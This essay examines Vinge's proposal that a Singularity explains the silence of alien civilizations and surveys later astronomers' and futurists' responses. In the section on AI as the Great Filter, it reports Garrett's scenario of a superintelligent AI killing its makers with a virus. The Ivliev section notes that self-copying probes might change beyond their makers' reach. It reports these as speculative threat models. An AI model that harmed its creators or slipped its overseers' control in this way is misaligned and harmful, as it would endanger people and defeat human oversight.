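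They also allow a rough test of Vinge's duality. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that all civilizations go quiet after a Singularity, and that if they don't, any galaxy with other civilizations would look busy. A silent sky is then certain if the idea is true, and 52% likely if it is false, since we might be alone. By Bayes' rule, seeing a silent sky should raise your 10% to about 18%. Whatever figure you start with, the silence multiplies the odds that the idea is true by about 1.9.

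Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reached a similar conclusion by their own method. Taking the silence into account lowered their median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, but lowered their median estimate of a civilization's lifetime by a factor of two at most. On their figures, we can learn a good deal from the silence about the origin of life but very little about our future.

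This depends on how little we know about the origin of life. If biologists found that life had started twice independently in the Solar System, the chance that we are alone would fall, and there would be more need for another explanation of the silence, such as a Singularity.

### Do survivors soon create superhuman minds?

In 2009 Vinge told McCauley that his forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 was still "on track", though he now excluded catastrophes such as nuclear war. By late 2026, AI had solved long-open problems in mathematics but had not yet surpassed the best people in every field. People who follow AI disagreed about whether that would take a few years or more than a decade.

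Who is right hardly matters for the Fermi paradox. Even if superhuman minds took another thousand years to appear, that would be a thousandth of the shortest estimate of the time needed to settle the galaxy. Ships traveling at 1% of the speed of light would cover only ten light-years in that time.

A permanent barrier would matter much more. In his 1998 replies, Vinge described "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each further gain in effectiveness would require multiplying the hardware's power again. If this were true everywhere, no civilization would have a Singularity, and the explanation would fail for all of them.

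Vinge also suggested how to tell whether humans were heading for the barrier or the Singularity. If engineers kept building software by deterministic methods, he would bet on the barrier. If the most powerful machines came to depend on nondeterministic, biological approaches, the Singularity was more likely. Today's leading AI systems fit the second case because they are neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line. This gives some support to his forecast about humans, but it is evidence from only one planet.

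### Who would still be visible?

In his 1998 replies, Vinge also gave his most specific ideas about why we might overlook superhuman minds. We might mistake one for "just another force of nature", as people could with the Zones in his novels. Or such minds might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster.

But he added that there might still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains". He was thinking of the danger to humans, but the remark also weakens the explanation of the silence, because a second-rate superhuman could still build things that astronomers would see.

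Ordinary people who remain after a singularity could also reveal a civilization. In 1993 Vinge hoped that those who remained unaltered would be treated kindly, and in 2002 he thought there could be a place for normal humans as a "safety reservoir" in case of technical disasters. If other species keep such reservoirs, the singularity can explain the Fermi paradox only if each one stays quiet for as long as it lasts. Later writers objected that the greatest minds would themselves spread visibly, but even if those minds all withdrew, the ordinary people left behind could still be detected.

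Suppose a thousand civilizations have arisen in the galaxy, and each has a 1% chance of staying visible. We should then expect about ten visible ones, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.004%. If each has a 0.1% chance of staying visible, we should expect one, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 37%. For the chance of seeing none to be at least 95%, each civilization's chance of staying visible could be no more than about 1 in 19,500.

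The chances of different exceptions also add up. A civilization might never have a Singularity, or its lesser superhumans might be conspicuous, or the people it left behind might be. If each of these three exceptions has a 0.1% chance in each civilization, the chance that all thousand civilizations are silent falls to about 5%. Kurzweil raised the same difficulty in the 2002 chat. He could believe that one or a few civilizations had destroyed themselves, but not that millions or billions had all done so or decided to hide.

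These calculations treat each civilization's fate as independent of the others. If the fates are independent, the Singularity breaks the rule of non-exclusivity, just as universal self-destruction does.

The best reply comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, which argues that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government feared it. Each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. If the same pressure acts on every technological species, they could all reach the Singularity for the same reason rather than through a thousand unrelated accidents. A shared cause can also make a silent galaxy much more likely than independent causes would. If there were a 50% chance that some universal tendency silenced every civilization, the chance of a silent galaxy would be at least 50%, no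 matter how many civilizations had arisen.

Vinge was writing about "humans' natural competitiveness", so the reply applies to aliens only if they are competitive too. Natural selection makes that likely, though a species with a single stable government might hold back.

Even then, competition would explain only why every civilization creates superhuman minds, not why those minds all go quiet. Their silence would need a separate shared cause, and competition is a poor candidate because a mind that collects more energy and material than its rivals has an advantage over them. In the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Vinge said he expected resources to remain scarce after the Singularity, which would give such minds a reason to use the stars.

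## Later writers on the Singularity and the missing aliens (1998–2026)

Vinge never settled what superhuman minds would do with the stars. Later writers gave firmer but conflicting answers. They variously proposed that such minds leave the visible universe, fill it, die out, or never arise. A few were responding to Vinge, while others came to the question from astronomy.

### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart thinks that advanced civilizations disappear into ever smaller and denser forms. He proposed this in 2002 and restated it about ten years later in *The transcension hypothesis*. In the paper's subtitle, he claims that such civilizations "invariably leave our universe".

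Smart's argument starts from biology. Identical twins differ in many details but go through the same stages of growth in the same order. Smart believes the universe also combines unpredictable evolution with predictable development, so civilizations everywhere should go through similar stages. *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) connects this idea with the speculation that universes reproduce, in which case selection could have shaped what happens inside them.

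One of these stages is compression, in which an advancing civilization uses less space, time, energy and matter for each operation. Part of its appeal is that minds could exchange data faster, an advantage Vinge also saw in neutron stars. Light crosses a one-meter machine in about three billionths of a second but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. If a mind were split between two stars that far apart, each half would wait more than eight years for a reply from the other.

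Compression ends at the black hole, the densest object physics allows. Smart told Universe Today that black holes might also be the best possible energy sources and lenses. Time runs slowly near a black hole's edge, so a civilization there could skip billions of years, much as Vinge's travelers did in their bobbles. It could then meet others that had done the same.

Expansion then has little benefit, since it would scatter a civilization over distances that slow its thinking. Smart also argues on ethical grounds that if only two-way exchanges make minds more complex, a meeting at a black hole is worth more than a broadcast to strangers who can't answer.

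He also suggests a test. Astronomers should see each planet's accidental signals stop as its inhabitants turn inward. A planet that leaked signals for many thousands of years would count against the hypothesis, and so would a large, obviously engineered region of space. The test is far out of reach for now. Astronomers have not found any planet that leaks signals, and if the leaks last 200 years, they would have to watch about 20 such planets to expect one to go quiet in any given decade.

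Universe Today traces the idea from the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in the 1930s through Vinge's 1993 essay to Smart. But to predict that aliens will be silent, Smart has to give up the point that mattered most to Vinge, that nobody can foresee what happens after the Singularity. In his 2021 essay, which doesn't mention Vinge, he calls machine life inevitable on Earthlike planets and admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

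The main objection is that a civilization can turn inward and still send something out. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that sending backups to other stars is worthwhile when *pV* > *c*. Here *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization living in only one place, *V* is the value it puts on surviving, and *c* is the resources needed to send the backups. With automated industry *c* is tiny, so even a small risk makes backups worthwhile. A civilization could keep 99.9% of its computing beside a black hole and use the rest for probes, whereas Smart's claim about what civilizations "invariably" do requires that none ever sends them.

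A civilization that turned inward might still be detectable. The astronomer Avi Loeb told Universe Today that even the most advanced civilization must give off waste heat. A black hole would hide the heat of anything inside it, but not the heat produced in getting there.

*The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) still defends the idea, attributing our failure to detect advanced aliens to an "unconstrained transcension". Ivliev's objection applies here too, unless the departing civilizations leave no machines behind.

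### Kurzweil's expanding minds

Ray Kurzweil shares Vinge's belief in a coming Singularity but draws the opposite conclusion about aliens. In *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, Kurzweil (2008) rejected the view, common among people searching for alien signals, that millions of technological civilizations must exist within range.

In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil argued that the power of intelligence grows exponentially and will eventually "change the destiny of the universe". If so, a civilization could begin engineering projects visible to distant astronomers within a few centuries of inventing radio. Civilizations even a few million years ahead of us should have reached that point long ago. Since we see no such projects, Kurzweil thinks we are probably the first, as he had told Vinge in their 2002 chat.

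This is the strongest objection to Vinge's suggestion because it accepts his forecast. The sooner superhuman minds arrive and the more they can do, the stranger it is that they have left the stars untouched.

Even if we can't know what such minds want, as Vinge could reply, that ignorance is no reason to expect silence. Suppose we have no idea how likely a post-Singularity civilization is to expand, so that every probability from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible, and suppose the same unknown probability applies to all of them. The chance that none of *n* civilizations expands is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is 9% for ten civilizations and 0.1% for a thousand. Anyone who expects silence from a thousand civilizations is therefore claiming to know that they hardly ever expand.

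One expanding lineage would be enough to make aliens detectable, and each civilization might produce many lineages. The minds in a civilization might disagree about whether to expand, and a minority that wanted to spread would not need the consent of those who stayed.

A better reply is that most expansions would leave nobody to notice them. One commenter on the LessWrong post *An optimistic solution to the Fermi paradox* observed that if a machine mind pursuing some goal had swept through our region, "we'd be dead, not observing an empty universe". Robin Hanson and colleagues built their "grabby aliens" model on a similar effect, in which civilizations like ours find themselves in places that no expanding civilization has reached yet.

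Fast expanders would also give little warning. If one set out from 100,000 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light, we would first see it about a thousand years before it arrived. At 10% of the speed of light, we would have 900,000 years. So an empty sky is less surprising than it looks, even if expanding civilizations exist far away. But this doesn't support Vinge's suggestion. The galaxy has been open to settlement for billions of years, so if nobody has arrived, expanding civilizations must be rare or distant, and we don't need a Singularity to explain why we haven't seen them.

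### AI as the Great Filter

In 1998, Hanson considered the absence of visible aliens without assuming that any had ever reached a Singularity. He coined the term "Great Filter" (Centauri Dreams, *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?*, 2024) for whatever stops nearly all matter from becoming a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The filter may lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins. If it lies in our future, we will probably not get through it either.

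In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett puts the filter just ahead of us. He uses the term "technological singularity" but does not discuss Vinge. He describes two ways AI could end a civilization. Rival groups might let it run their weapons, and a conflict could escalate into nuclear war before anyone could stop it. Or a superintelligent AI might come to see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and release a deadly virus.

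A species on several planets might survive either disaster. But Garrett thinks superintelligence could come within a few decades, while self-sustaining settlements on other planets may take centuries. Software can improve quickly, whereas energy and materials limit spacecraft. He expects the same order everywhere, so almost every civilization would face the danger while it still lived on one planet.

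He therefore estimates that a civilization sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. Using the Drake equation, he sets the product of the astronomical factors at about 0.1 and the product of the fractions for life, intelligence and technology at another 0.1, so one civilization appears in the galaxy every hundred years. The number sending signals at any time, *N*, is then 0.01 × *L*, where *L* is the number of years each one sends them. This gives one or two civilizations, which radio searches could easily miss.

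Garrett acknowledges that the second 0.1 is optimistic. Biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller, which would explain the galaxy's silence without AI.

His optimistic rate causes a different problem. One civilization per century for ten billion years would produce a hundred million civilizations, and Garrett assumes that all of them develop AI. If one in a million of those AIs outlived its makers and spread, a hundred would have done so by now. Garrett writes that a post-biological civilization would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilizations as further evidence for a filter.

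But of his two disasters, only nuclear war could explain that absence, because it might destroy the machines along with their makers. An AI that killed its makers with a virus would still be there afterward. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter cannot explain the silence if it comes after a civilization has developed self-copying probes, since the probes can carry on without their makers.

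De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, estimated whether we would be more likely to detect biological or artificial intelligence. He drew the factors of the Drake equation at random 100,000 times, much as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had done, but counted the two kinds separately. Artificial intelligences needed one more step to arise, but their median lifetime was a million years, against a thousand for biological ones. Artificial intelligence was the dominant detectable kind in the galaxy in 48% of the runs and biological intelligence in 16%, while 36% had neither. When he raised the median lifetime of artificial intelligences to 100 million years, they were dominant in 75% of the runs.

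De Visscher counted only AIs able to communicate across interstellar space, so these percentages do not show that an AI would be visible. He also counted AI as dominant whenever both kinds were present. When he allowed for much lower odds that life begins, the galaxy was empty in about 95% of the runs. His results show that AIs don't have to be common to dominate what we might detect, as long as they last.

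In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) argues that contraception leads intelligent species to shrink until they die out. This avoids the problem of the surviving AI because, in his account, their machines never become conscious, remain tools, and stop working when their makers are gone. But a probe doesn't have to be conscious to copy itself, and a species in slow decline would have plenty of time to launch one.

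Garrett has since moved closer to Vinge's suggestion that aliens become too weird for us. According to Universe Today, his *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that civilizations may become post-biological and accelerate past any phase we could recognize or detect. This would shorten the window for radio searches even if civilizations survive. Kurzweil's objection then applies again, because the post-biological minds would have to stay hidden after that window closes.

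### A Singularity that never comes

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), the astrophysicist Robin Corbet cites Vinge's 1993 essay and doubts its forecast. He prefers the least exciting explanation for the missing aliens that physics allows, in which technology everywhere levels off somewhat above our own and the galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations at that level. None of them builds structures around stars, because such structures are either impossible or pointless.

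Corbet offers some signs that progress is already slowing: papers and patents have become less disruptive, computer chips are improving more slowly, and Americans have used less energy per person since 1979. Corbet also describes AI as apparently far from general intelligence. That assessment looked much less convincing a year later, when AI was solving long-open problems in mathematics. But Corbet adds that a Singularity, if it comes, might change the virtual world far more than the physical one, and fast progress in mathematics doesn't refute that.

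Corbet accepts that even a plateau not far above our own technology would allow slow interstellar probes. The explanation therefore also needs a reason why nobody sends them everywhere. Corbet suggests that civilizations get bored, because each new one they find is much like the last, and still fear that self-copying probes will turn on their makers.

In Corbet's illustrative model, the galaxy has 100,000 civilizations, and each stops exploring after it has met a hundred others. If a civilization's probes advance at 0.1% of the speed of light, they travel some 1,800 light-years over about 1.85 million years before it stops. Each civilization explores only about 0.1% of the galaxy.

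However, if 100,000 civilizations each explored 0.1% of the galaxy, the Solar System would lie within range of about a hundred of them. Corbet says finding an alien artifact here would disprove the hypothesis. An untouched Solar System fits the model only if most civilizations never send such probes. Corbet thinks this could happen if they first pick up stray radio signals from their neighbors and lose interest in going. That again requires nearly all of them to make the same choice.

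### Rational machines and quiet probes

In a 2026 article, the astronomer Sergey Popov gave a different reason for civilizations not to settle the galaxy. As Ivliev summarizes it, civilizations become too complex for their members to manage, so they hand more and more decisions to AI. If they want to settle the galaxy mostly for prestige or romance, a rational AI will drop the project.

Ivliev agrees about prestige but not about expansion in general. Whether expansion is rational depends on one's goals, and an AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to put copies around other stars. Ivliev builds not on Vinge but on Popov and a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who warned that humans might become passengers in the conquest of space.

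Sending probes would take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would provide a probe for each of the roughly 10,000 star systems that Ivliev counts within 100 light-years. At 1% of the speed of light, probes could cross the galaxy in ten million years, well within the range Hart and Tipler gave.

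Besides requiring money and energy, a backup would be risky. If it can repair and copy itself, it may also change, and radio signals from its makers would take years to reach it. Ivliev answers that a careful civilization would limit the copying and keep the power to shut each probe down. The risk might still deter many civilizations, but it is harder to believe that it would deter all of them.

Ivliev expects successful expansion to be quiet, with small probes that lie dormant for long periods and give off little heat. But he thinks one old civilization with this technology would probably have left something in or near the Solar System, and he concludes that none arose within reach of us. Like Kurzweil's argument, this "quiet expansion filter" attributes the silence to the rarity of such civilizations, but it does not require expanding minds to rebuild the stars. Its evidence is weak because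 hardly anyone has looked for such probes, and quieter ones would be easier to miss.

### What the searches have ruled out

Searches for waste heat have given the clearest negative results. Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which used infrared data from the WISE space telescope to look for galaxies where a civilization had turned much of the starlight into heat. The survey found no obvious case. This is evidence against minds that take over whole galaxies, which Kurzweil's argument would lead us to expect from any civilization old enough.

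The results for single stars are less clear. According to Corbet, of two searches published in 2024, one found 54 stars and the other seven that give off more infrared light than expected, which might come from structures built to collect the stars' energy. Another astronomer has questioned these candidates, and nobody has confirmed any of them.

Radio searches rule out much less. When astronomers have looked again for candidate signals, they have found none of them. But even if civilizations appeared at Crawford's optimistic rate of one a year and each lasted a thousand years, only about one star in a hundred million would have one now. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, possibly too far for present searches to detect. Garrett adds that large radio telescopes see only a very small part of the sky at a time.

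Crawford wants more searches of the Solar System, because alien artifacts could have collected here for 4.5 billion years, whether or not their makers still exist. We know that no aliens ever took over the Earth, because we would not have evolved if they had. We know much less about the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where few people have looked for artifacts.

Crawford sees only two plausible answers to the paradox. Either technological civilizations have always been very rare, or they are deliberately hiding from us, which astronomers call the zoo hypothesis. He doubts the second answer if there are many civilizations, because they would all have to follow the same rules.

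One of the searches he recommends could find traces of civilizations that have already vanished. Mining and building in space produce debris, and the pressure of starlight pushes the finest specks into interstellar space. Some could have landed on the Moon, where the soil may still contain micron-sized grains of unusual alloys. A civilization that mined its asteroids before its Singularity would have left such dust, whatever it became afterward.
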